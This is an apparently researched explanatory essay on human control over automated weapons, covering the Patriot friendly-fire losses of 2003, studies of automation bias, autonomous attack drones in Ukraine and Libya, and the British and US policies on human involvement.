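Engineers had adapted the rules for automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. There are no friendly jets at that height, and in a nuclear war commanders would have accepted a high risk of mistakes. Patriot covers lower altitudes, which are much more crowded. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, crews had guidance not to use automatic mode.

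Crews used the Patriot's automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War because they could not engage Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles fast enough by hand. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft, but the batteries hit none, and the Army came to trust the mode. He wrote a paper in 1992 warning of the risks. After the 2003 losses, one of the Army's investigators told him that he had predicted everything that happened.

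A Patriot crew has little time to decide whether to fire at a ballistic missile. In a hypothetical case, a missile travels at 1.5 kilometres a second and the radar detects it 90 kilometres away, a minute before it lands. If the radar needs ten seconds to establish the track and the interceptor needs twenty to reach the missile, the crew has thirty seconds to decide. If ten such missiles arrive together, a single operator has three seconds for each.

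### The Tornado, March 22

On the night of March 22, 2003, two British Tornado jets were returning from Iraq to an air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent, at almost 18,000 feet, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). A Patriot crew's screen showed the jet as an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them. They queried the track and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to engage. They fired, and the missile killed both men aboard instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* identifies them as Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, the pilot, and Flight Lieutenant David Williams, the navigator.

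The crew did not break any rules. Patriot batteries had no orders to defend against aircraft in this war, but they were allowed to fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence, and the software had classified the Tornado as one.

Several things had gone wrong before that symbol appeared. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and its crew had no cockpit warning of it. The battery had not loaded the second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft also used, though a power failure might have stopped the Tornado from replying to that code too. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were also very broad, because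 they covered the many types available worldwide and not just the threat from Iraq.

The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry thought a delay would probably have saved the aircraft, because the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had not focused on spotting false alarms.

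US Central Command's inquiry attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British explanation is more useful because some transponders are bound to fail among tens of thousands of flights, and a safe procedure has to allow for that.

It is not entirely clear whether a person fired this missile. The British report says the crew launched it. Hawley attributes both losses to the Army's reliance on automatic mode, in which the crew would only have had to let the engagement run. A crew trained to trust the symbol on the screen may not have felt much difference between launching the missile and letting the system launch it.

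### The F/A-18, April 2

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. According to Hawley, they kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody switched a launcher back to ready. In effect, this put a human in the loop, although the system was designed to have one on the loop.

On April 2, Lieutenant Nathan White, a 30-year-old US Navy pilot, was returning from a mission in an F/A-18 near Karbala. His last e-mail home had named American Patriot missiles as one of his main worries, UPI (2003) reported. By Hawley's account, radar interference made the Patriot system register a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready as a precaution, but he either did not know or had forgotten that they were in automatic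 mode. The system fired from the first available launcher. As the interceptor neared its supposed target, it switched on its own seeker, which detected White's jet rather than a ballistic missile, and White was killed.

Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), gives a different account. One battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which also marked it as a missile. Seconds later, another battery, nearer the front, reported a missile heading towards it. Each report made the operators more confident in the others, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched. The summary does not explain how the jet was mistaken for a much faster missile, and the published accounts do not give the time anyone had to decide.

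In Hawley's version, nobody decided to fire. The director had overlooked a setting that turned an order to get ready into an order to shoot. In Central Command's version, a person did give the order, on evidence that seemed to come from several sources. But two radars of the same type, with the same software, can make the same mistake, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. Hawley's account has the advantage of explaining where the missile track came from.

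An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he did not abort the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. In December 2004, Central Command said that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, who had flown combat missions in Vietnam, told the Post that he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

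### Why the crews believed the screen

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It found that the encrypted friend-or-foe identification system had worked very badly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that air-defence systems did not share what they detected, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The board criticized Patriot itself because its operating protocol was largely automatic and the Army had taught operators to trust the software. That would make sense under heavy missile attack, but in this war the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

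These numbers affect how much a crew should trust an alarm. Suppose the software mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile and never misses a real one. Both the error rate and the heavy attack in the right-hand column are hypothetical.

| | Iraq in 2003 | A heavy missile attack |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly flights | 41,000 | 41,000 |
| Enemy missiles | 9 | 900 |
| False alarms | about 4 | about 4 |
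| Share of alarms that are false | 31% | 0.5% |

The software performs equally well in both columns, but a crew that trusts every alarm is nearly always right in the heavy attack and wrong almost a third of the time in the other scenario. Hawley counts eleven Patriot engagements in the 2003 war, two of which brought down friendly aircraft.

Crews also had to judge these alarms after long periods of waiting. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane at Fort Bliss, the home of the Army's air-defence school, asked how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts this is possible. People who only monitor a machine lose track of the situation and are slower to intervene, and over the years they lose the skill to do the job themselves. A supervisor needs to understand the system well enough to tell when it is wrong, which usually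 takes more training than operating it by hand, but the Army reduced Patriot crews' training after 1991.

Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. American air defences had long been required to have "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined the term. In his experience, officials considered the requirement met with little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

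Ding (2024), writing in the Texas National Security Review, examines earlier decisions by procurement officials and contractors about how the software would be developed. He considers these decisions central to how software contributed to the risk of such accidents, though he does not deny that people also made errors. In the Tornado case, for example, the crew had a minute to question a label based on broad criteria, which others had set without such time pressure.

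### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias, or relying on a machine more than its reliability justifies, can cause two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone acts on a machine's incorrect recommendation, as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did. In an error of omission, someone does nothing because the machine raised no alarm, as happened before the Minab strike.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; final version 2024) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task similar to a Patriot crew's. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with parts of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds for each identification. In most rounds they then received a suggestion from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer.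 The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was correct and whether the adviser was well tested or still in training.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with a suggestion. The adviser agreed with them about half the time, which gave them little reason to switch. If nearly all the changes followed a disagreement, people gave way in about 46% of disagreements. Some of those changes were right, so this figure measures how often people follow advice, not how biased they are.

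Horowitz and Kahn estimated that, in the rounds with AI advice, people with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of switching, compared with 25% for those with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. They compare this to how beginners in many fields become overconfident after learning a little. This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make an army's operators trust it more than no introduction would. People who did well in practice also switched less.

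In the first experiment in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people took part in a simulated drone mission. They saw eight images, marked as enemies or civilians, for 0.65 seconds each, and then had to remember how one of them had been marked. A humanoid robot, which had told them it could be wrong, agreed or disagreed with them at random, so its advice was worthless by design. The participants then decided whether to fire a missile.

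When the robot gave a different answer, people reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. It would have fallen to about 46% if they had reversed correct and incorrect identifications equally often. So they kept some judgement of their own but did much worse than if they had ignored the robot. They never learned whether they had been right, so they could not discover that its answers were random. Soldiers often don't find out quickly whether they were right either, though a Patriot crew would at least have had test results for its system.

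Experts also follow wrong advice from automated systems. A 2026 review of AI in medicine, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of mammograms rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Patriot crews had similarly spent years hearing that their system was right.

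Better software can make this worse, because someone who has never seen a machine fail has little reason to check it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites earlier research which found that people made more errors of this kind with automation that was consistently very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

Kahn and colleagues also report the most encouraging result for armed forces. In May 2025 they gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to distorted judgement and better at matching their trust to the algorithm. Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain this but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers, fewer than half of those invited. The survey typically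 took them 12 minutes, so it did not test their judgement after a long night of watching a quiet radar screen.

*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a 2025 study, examined fatigue in people detecting undersea threats. Software that pointed out possible targets did not improve their performance at times of day when they were alert. When they were tired, the software kept their detection from getting worse, but they became more confident in their false alarms. Neither this study nor the cadet survey reproduces the minute in which the Patriot crew had to decide whether to fire on the Tornado. A direct test would need trained crews, long shifts and rare alarms.

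### Would a decision for every shot be safer?

The case for automatic defence is strong when many missiles arrive at once. An operator with three seconds for each of ten missiles cannot examine any of them, and a commander who insists on human approval may lose the base or ship and everyone on it. Hawley accepts this despite his criticism, and warns that operators who distrust the automation and supervise it too closely could also be overwhelmed. US policy reflects this argument by exempting some supervised defences from the senior review it requires for other autonomous weapons.

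Patriot also did its main job in 2003. The Defense Science Board judged eight of its nine engagements with ballistic missiles successes and the ninth a probable success, and no Iraqi missile that the batteries engaged caused damage or deaths. After White's death, the US Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that there is often no time to get approval to engage a ballistic missile. The rule's effect on missile defence was never tested, because Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop.

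People also make terrible mistakes when they make the decision themselves. On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. They cite it as a case of algorithm aversion, in which people discard good advice from a machine. Ding, though, counts it among the accidents that poor software choices contributed to. If he is right, the crew did not simply overrule a clear and correct answer, and the case is weaker evidence of how people would perform without automation.

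In December 2024 another cruiser, the USS *Gettysburg*, fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea and hit one, whose crew ejected safely. The ship's crew had mistaken a jet for an anti-ship missile, and a radio call raised the alarm: "Stop shooting at us", according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Task & Purpose reported that the Navy's investigation found the captain's decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent". The Navy had relieved him of command in January 2025.

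The losses of 2026 are harder to learn from. In March, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack, and all six crew members survived (Ryan, *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*). New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported that most observers suspected a Patriot battery, while the Wall Street Journal's sources blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet. On December 4 the US lost an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz to what the military called "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft, according to Scripps News' *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'* (2026).

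A compromise that required human approval to fire at aircraft but allowed automatic fire at missiles would not have saved either aircraft in 2003, because the software had classified both as missiles. Under such a rule, the system could fire on a misclassified aircraft without the human review that might have caught the error.

It would be better to match the Patriot's operating mode to the threat. Nine missiles in 30 days left more room for human involvement than a mass attack would, and the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, supported by changes to software, displays and training. Some other remedies do not depend on the operator's alertness. The board wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft, and the head of the RAF's Strike Command called for an IFF check with every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.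 Either of his measures might have alerted the Tornado's crew to their failed transponder while they could still act.

The Army changed its training after 2003. It began teaching crews that the system can be wrong and how to query its classifications, and it added checks before engagement. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that soldiers moved on before they became truly proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, crews still had incidents like those of 2003, especially when events didn't follow the script.

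## Attack drones in Libya and Ukraine: machines that choose or finish the target alone

A Patriot operator can abort a missile in flight, but pilots of attack drones in Ukraine often lose contact with the drone shortly before it hits. Engineers have therefore given many drones software that flies the last stretch without the pilot.

Attack drones differ in how much a person decides before the software takes over. With terminal guidance, a pilot picks out one object, such as a particular truck, and software steers the drone into it. In a *limited search*, a commander sets an area and a type of target, and the weapon attacks any match it finds there. In an *unlimited search*, the weapon attacks without limits on area or target type. Both kinds of search count as fully autonomous targeting, because no person chooses the individual object that the weapon attacks.

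### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

In 2025 a Ukrainian pilot, call sign Lipa, and his navigator, Bober, targeted a Russian drone team that seemed to have moved into abandoned warehouses near the border (The New York Times, *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone*, 2025). Russian jammers had already stopped another pilot's two attempts with ordinary quadcopters. Lipa flew a Bumblebee, a drone supplied by a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Bober compared the camera picture with a digital map and agreed that they had the right building. Lipa then flipped a switch, and the Bumblebee dived by itself. It lost its signal on the way down but still hit an outside wall and exploded. Nobody could tell whether it had harmed any soldiers.

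The pilot of an ordinary drone receives its video and sends it commands by radio. A jammer floods those frequencies with noise until the picture breaks up and the commands no longer arrive. Armies put jammers around whatever they most want to protect, so the link tends to fail close to the target. Hills and distance can also block the signal, and a steep dive can interrupt a satellite connection, as Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider in an interview summarised by the Bulgarian site Dnes.bg. Software aboard the drone can steer it through the last part of the flight without a link.

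The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics sells this function as a small module for other makers' drones. The pilot puts a cursor on an object and approves the attack, and the module follows the object even if it moves. Its range grew from 400 metres in early versions to 2,000 metres by summer 2025. At 100 kilometres an hour, that lengthens the unsupervised part of the flight from 14 seconds to 72. In a demonstration that The New York Times watched, the pilot twice took back control just before the drone would have hit a car, but he could do so only because nobody was jamming his signal.

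Most figures on use and accuracy come from the sellers. NORDA had delivered more than 50,000 modules to front-line units by the end of 2025. A sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee listed more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025, and pilots told the Times they had flown thousands more since. The pamphlet also claimed a direct-hit rate above 70%, according to a January 2026 report by DroneXL, a drone news site. Technicians who work with such weapons told the Times that the weapons tend to be less accurate than those under skilled human control. Both statements may be true, because a skilled pilot's advantage depends on a clear link, without which the pilot cannot steer. At the end of 2025, drones under full human control were still far more common and caused most battlefield wounds.

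A hit rate also does not measure whether the pilot chose the right target. Suppose pilots choose 100 targets, 10 of which are civilian cars mistaken for military vehicles. If only 30% of the drones get through jamming, they hit 27 military vehicles and 3 civilian cars on average. If terminal guidance raises the rate to 70%, they hit 63 military vehicles and 7 civilian cars. The software more than doubles both numbers, but 10% of the strikes still hit civilian cars.

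It is harder to tell whether a person or the drone picked the target when the drone has a longer range. Zhluktenko cited the Hornet as a drone that keeps tracking a target its operator has chosen, and said it connects to the operator through a Starlink satellite terminal. Nick Brown of Janes told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of these drones towards a "rough target area" more than 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto military targets "as they find them" (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). Zhluktenko is describing terminal guidance, while Brown seems to describe a limited search. Ukrainian units may be using the same drone in both ways, depending on whether the satellite link holds.

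### The Harpy and its radars

Drones that search a limited area for targets are decades old. Israel Aerospace Industries, which developed the Harpy in the 1980s to destroy air defences, calls it an autonomous weapon. A crew launches it from the ground into a chosen area, where it can circle for up to nine hours. It dives on any radar whose signals it detects. The long wait is useful because air-defence troops often switch off their radars to hide them, as James Vincent of The Verge explains in an article reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case in the ICRC's online casebook.

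A commander who launches a Harpy at six in the morning doesn't know which radar it will hit, or whether it will hit one at all, and the strike may not come until three in the afternoon. The Harpy has drawn much less alarm than newer weapons because it targets air-defence radars, and few civilians own anything that emits a similar signal. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, told The Verge that a child walking down the street won't have a high-powered radar in a backpack, but that image-recognition software might mistake the child for a soldier. Letting a weapon find its own target after launch can therefore be fairly safe or very dangerous, depending on how reliably its sensor distinguishes military objects from everything else.

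### What the UN panel reported from Libya

The Kargu-2, a quadcopter made by the Turkish company STM, can be flown by hand or can steer itself using a camera and image recognition. STM advertised that it could respond to targets including vehicles and people. In March 2020, forces of Libya's UN-backed government broke out of Tripoli and drove back the troops of Khalifa Haftar. *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), a report by UN investigators to the Security Council, describes the pursuit.

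The panel wrote that supply convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged". It attributed the attacks to armed drones "or" to loitering munitions and what it called lethal autonomous weapons systems, and gave the Kargu-2 as an example. It said the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator, which gave them "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

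The passage does not establish that a robot hunted people by itself, though newspapers reported it as the first such case. Because the panel wrote "or", it is unclear whether a Kargu-2 or a remotely piloted aircraft made any particular attack. The words "programmed to attack" describe what the weapon could do without a link, but a crew can also keep the link and fly such a drone by hand. The panel did not report any deaths from an attack by a drone acting alone, and Al-Monitor (2021) noted that the panel did not specify whether anyone had died at all.

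The next paragraph of the report mentions "significant casualties", which The Verge took to be among Haftar's forces. But in the text Rešlová reprints, the report says "these" suffered the casualties, and the word seems to refer to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, mentioned at the end of the previous sentence. The panel may therefore have meant wrecked launchers rather than dead soldiers. Long-range rockets and howitzers were also used in the offensive, which makes it even harder to attribute a death to one drone.

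Experts disagreed about how much to infer from the panel's findings. Kallenborn thought the panel heavily implied that the drones had used machine learning to pick targets. Jack McDonald, of the war studies department at King's College London, thought the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but that "we don't necessarily know if it was". Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported STM's denial that the drone could strike autonomously, which is hard to reconcile with the company's own advertising. McDonald's reading is the safest, because the panel showed that the weapon was probably present and said it could operate alone, but did not establish whether it had.

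### A test near Chasiv Yar

No public evidence confirms an unlimited search in war. The nearest reported case is a test that the Ukrainian drone maker Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy described to journalists in June 2026, at an event organised by a Ukrainian embassy. By his account, which New Scientist published and the Ukrainian site Glavcom summarised in detail, the test took place two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. A unit sent ten quadcopters three to five kilometres towards the front, and after about ten minutes of flight they switched to a mode in which nobody could watch or intervene. He called it "Terminator mode" and, according to Tom's Hardware, said "Everything it sees will be killed".

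The unit had limited the search to an area but had set hardly any limit on the type of target. "Everything" includes medics, the wounded and soldiers who surrender. The law protects them even at a front line from which most civilians had fled, where such broad targeting might have seemed acceptable.

The evidence for the deaths is thin. Piloted drones flew over afterwards and found a couple of dead soldiers and a destroyed truck, and those present concluded that the ten quadcopters had done it. No recording shows the attacks, and many other weapons were in use on that stretch of front. HuffPost's Greek edition noted that Kokhanovskyy did not supervise the test himself. He also sells drones, but he was admitting to something that Ukraine officially does not do. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and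 probably won't.

The reported capabilities of other drones also go beyond what anyone has seen them do. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* describes the Russian V2U, which Ukrainian forces intercepted in October 2025, as identifying and selecting targets independently. Ukraine's Saker Scout can look for 47 types of military equipment as well as infantry, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. But Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* concluded from more than a dozen interviews that no drone yet navigates, detects, selects and strikes without a pilot "all in one package". That test is stricter than the definition of an autonomous weapon, which the Harpy meets without image recognition.

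### What somebody knows at the moment of impact

The table sets the three arrangements beside a system that only recommends targets, such as Maven.

| Arrangement | What a person has decided | What that person can know when the weapon hits |
|---|---|---|
| Software recommends a target | To strike this target | What the file showed at approval, plus any later check |
| Terminal guidance | To strike this object | Which object it is, and how it looked until the link failed |
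| Limited search | The area, the time and the type of target | That something of this type may be hit, but not which one, where or when |
| Unlimited search | To release the weapon | Almost nothing, perhaps not even that it has attacked |

These are upper limits. Lipa and Bober had a surveillance report, a live picture and a map, and could choose not to attack. By their own account, the Israeli officers who approved the names generated by Lavender checked much less. A drone that finishes its attack alone can therefore carry out a better-informed human decision than a weapon that waits for approval. Even so, the two Ukrainians had checked only which building it was and knew little about who was inside.

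Terminal guidance loses this advantage if the pilot also relies on software to find the target. In October 2026 Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe, quoted praise for a system in which the AI detects a target from a kilometre away and marks it with a square, though the operator may not see the target at all. A pilot who approves a marked object too small to recognise is relying on the software's identification, much like the person who presses a button when a light bulb comes on.

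Software that recommends targets and drones that search for them alone differ most in what happens after a mistake. If the software keeps mistaking ambulances for troop carriers, an attentive reviewer can reject the first recommendation and warn everyone else. If two hundred drones with the same software were released without a communications link, they would all be prone to the same error, and their users might not learn of it until they saw the wreckage.

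### When the human step is a setting

Transformer reported in 2026 that people remain involved at some point with every such weapon, often because of a hardware limitation "but sometimes just as a software choice". It did not name the drones. Whether the claim holds depends on what the machine does before the person acts.

NORDA's module, as the Times describes it, follows whatever the pilot has put the cursor on. When the test pilot turned the drone round, he could have locked it on to the van he was sitting in. To work without a pilot, the module would need another component that can tell a tank from a van. The Bumblebee's pamphlet, by contrast, advertises software that recognises and highlights targets. Once a drone can both recognise a target and steer into it, the pilot's approval is needed only because the designers chose to require it. Kokhanovskyy's description of autonomy as a "mode"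 fits this, and the same idea applies beyond drones. Britain's Asgard targeting network keeps a person in the loop, but Drone Wars UK's *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI* cites a report in The i Paper that it could technically run without human oversight.

Any promise to keep such a step therefore depends on a software permission that an update can remove. Small Wars Journal adds that militaries write rules for equipment when they acquire it, and have no good procedure for equipment whose abilities change a week later. Outsiders would struggle to notice if the step were removed. "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually," Kallenborn told The Verge, and a drone that attacks without a data link may leave no video or operator's log.

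The promise can still have an effect. Kokhanovskyy said that nobody had used his Terminator mode on a large scale, because Ukraine's defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. If the ban already applied in 2024, it failed to prevent one test but did prevent large-scale use. He also said that the government was talking to manufacturers about relaxing the ban. Without outside checks on software versions and approval records, the public can rely only on what the people who control the setting say.

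### Britain and NATO reconsider the rule

In May 2026 Al Carns, then Britain's armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that there must be a human in the loop, but also an "ability to take the human out of the loop when required". He said this was because Britain's adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop". To have that ability, an army must already own weapons that can select targets. The newspaper presented his remarks as part of a growing debate inside NATO over whether Western forces must relax ethical limits to compete. A senior British military official said in a December 2025 lecture that machines were "already hunting humans" in Ukraine.

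Carns said his view was consistent with existing policy, and the wording supports him. The 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". This allows weapons to select targets and leaves the government to judge how much involvement suits the context, so the policy was already looser than the debate about letting people stop choosing every target suggested. In 2024 Britain told the UN that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any, but it defined them as weapons without context-appropriate human involvement. A Harpy might fall outside that definition if a commander's choice of area counts as enough involvement. Carns said that some British missiles already fly forward, identify targets and strike them.

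Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, accepted in the same article that removing people from targeting decisions would not break any specific British commitment. But she warned that it could put heavy pressure on the legal rules about responsibility, foreseeability and the protection of civilians.

David Omand, a former head of the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, has changed his mind about autonomous weapons. In 2014 he chaired a commission that doubted whether they could tell civilians from combatants. In June 2026, according to the Bulgarian site Vesti.bg, he told The Guardian that recent AI could work within a moral framework designed by people, and that the speed of war would inevitably move people from in the loop to on the loop. His essay *Drone warfare with a moral code*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, still calls for human oversight. But a person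 on the loop needs a working link to stop an attack, and armies want autonomous drones largely because links fail. Heavy jamming would put Omand's supervisor out of the loop even if no one had decided to remove human control.

Over the following summer, Britain changed its prime minister once and its defence secretary twice (Drone Wars UK, *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes*, 2026). Cole and Wilkinson (2026) write in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that the new government has greater ambitions for military AI. The government's wording on human control has not changed. According to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*, Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, told Parliament that Britain would use autonomous weapons with context-appropriate human involvement.

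### Jamming, speed and what can change after launch

The military case for terminal guidance, in which a drone steers itself to a target the pilot has chosen, is strong. A rule requiring that a person can stop the drone until the last second would let an enemy defeat it with a jammer. The rule would also do little to protect civilians if the pilot has studied the target and the link fails ten seconds before impact. Jamming is a much weaker reason to let software choose the target, since a pilot can usually choose it before the link fails. Some Ukrainian drones also trail a fibre-optic cable that carries the pilot's commands, so radio jamming does not affect them. The case for letting software choose is strongest at long range, where the operator may have no link by the time the drone reaches the area.

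The other military argument is speed. The head of Ukraine's new defence AI centre told the Associated Press, in an article carried by NDTV, that its forces must decide faster than the enemy and that AI is "about our survival". Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia and hopes that one person can run several drones at once, which would leave less time for each target. American targeting doctrine makes a similar argument for completely autonomous systems. Speed matters most against other machines. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, a Ukrainian developer, says in the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* that a computer can see a target sooner than a person and react more nimbly. The article applies this to interceptors that would chase Russian attack drones, which have nobody aboard to surrender. The argument is weaker for a supply truck, because it has a driver and a commander can often take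 another minute to look at it.

McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, expects such distinctions to break down under pressure. She thinks a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones is plausible within a few years, and worries that the incentives to deploy them will displace human decisions about proportionality and civilians. But Anthony King, a war researcher at the University of Exeter, thinks human control is still the more effective and more ethical way to fight, Glavcom reported.

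Humanitarian organisations reply that the situation may have changed by the time a searching weapon strikes, because its user does not choose the precise time or place, as the ICRC said in a 2021 statement reprinted by Rešlová. A drone that flies 160 kilometres at 120 kilometres an hour arrives 80 minutes after launch. In that time, refugees may have joined a military convoy, or a truck that was carrying shells may have started carrying the wounded.

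Unlike a missile fired at fixed coordinates, a searching drone responds to what is there when it arrives, so it may pass over a spot that the truck has left. But it can only check for the features it was built to recognise, and a truck full of wounded soldiers may look exactly as it did when it carried shells. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that such weapons cannot understand the subtle clues by which people show their intentions.

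The errors are also hard to foresee. Kallenborn cited research in which changing a single pixel made image-recognition software give a completely different answer. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own could malfunction on the way and endanger civilians or its own side.

On May 7, 2026, two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia instead. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that the Latvian military had discussed another theory, in which jamming disrupted the drones and they locked on to the Latvian site by themselves. Nobody has publicly shown which explanation is right. If the second explanation is correct, the software recognised the type of target but attacked one in the wrong country. An operator with a map and a working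 link to the drones could have caught that mistake.

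## US Directive 3000.09: human judgment without a human in the loop

Since 2012, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 has called for weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", an older counterpart to Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement". The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve every shot, though people often think it does one or the other. The words "in the loop" do not appear in the 2023 text, and the Department of Defense may field a weapon that picks its own targets once the weapon has passed its tests and, in many cases, a review by senior officials.

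The January 2023 revision was the directive's first major update, according to *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* by Scharre (2023), who had led the working group that drafted the original. The revision expanded the directive from 15 pages to 24. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that it added a flow chart and a permanent working group to help officials through the review, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

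### What the 2023 text requires

The central rule requires weapons to be designed so that people can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, without requiring them to do so at a particular moment. The glossary defines "failure", "fielding" and "operator", but not "appropriate". A commander who chooses a valley, a two-hour window and a model of rocket launcher has exercised some judgement. The officials who review a particular weapon decide whether that is enough.

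The directive supports this rule with more specific requirements. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get further input from an operator. The controls must make clear to a trained operator which actions are the operator's and which are the machine's. The armed services must certify that operators are properly trained, and lawyers must review the weapon before the department buys or modifies it. If the software changes after fielding, the weapon needs new tests.

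The directive requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon to do so with "appropriate care" and to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the Pentagon's announcement, presents this duty as a carry-over from the earlier policy.

The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The glossary adds that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking anything. This standard is reasonable for any weapon, but the directive gives no figure for an acceptable level and no method for finding one.

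Of the six conditions for a meaningful approval, the directive does most to support understanding, because it requires testing and training. It also calls for technology that the relevant staff can audit, which helps with records. But it sets no minimum time for a decision and doesn't require any information about the target beyond what the weapon's own sensors supply. It is less clear on stopping an attack. It adopts the department's AI principles, one of which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but its definition of autonomous weapons includes those that no operator supervises. A munition out of radio contact could satisfy the principle only by shutting itself down.

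### Which weapons need senior approval

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice, before formal development begins and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also agree before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also agree before fielding. The directive exempts four groups of weapons from both reviews, and the table gives illustrative examples.

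| Exempt from senior review | Example |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode | A missile that homes in on the tank its operator chose |
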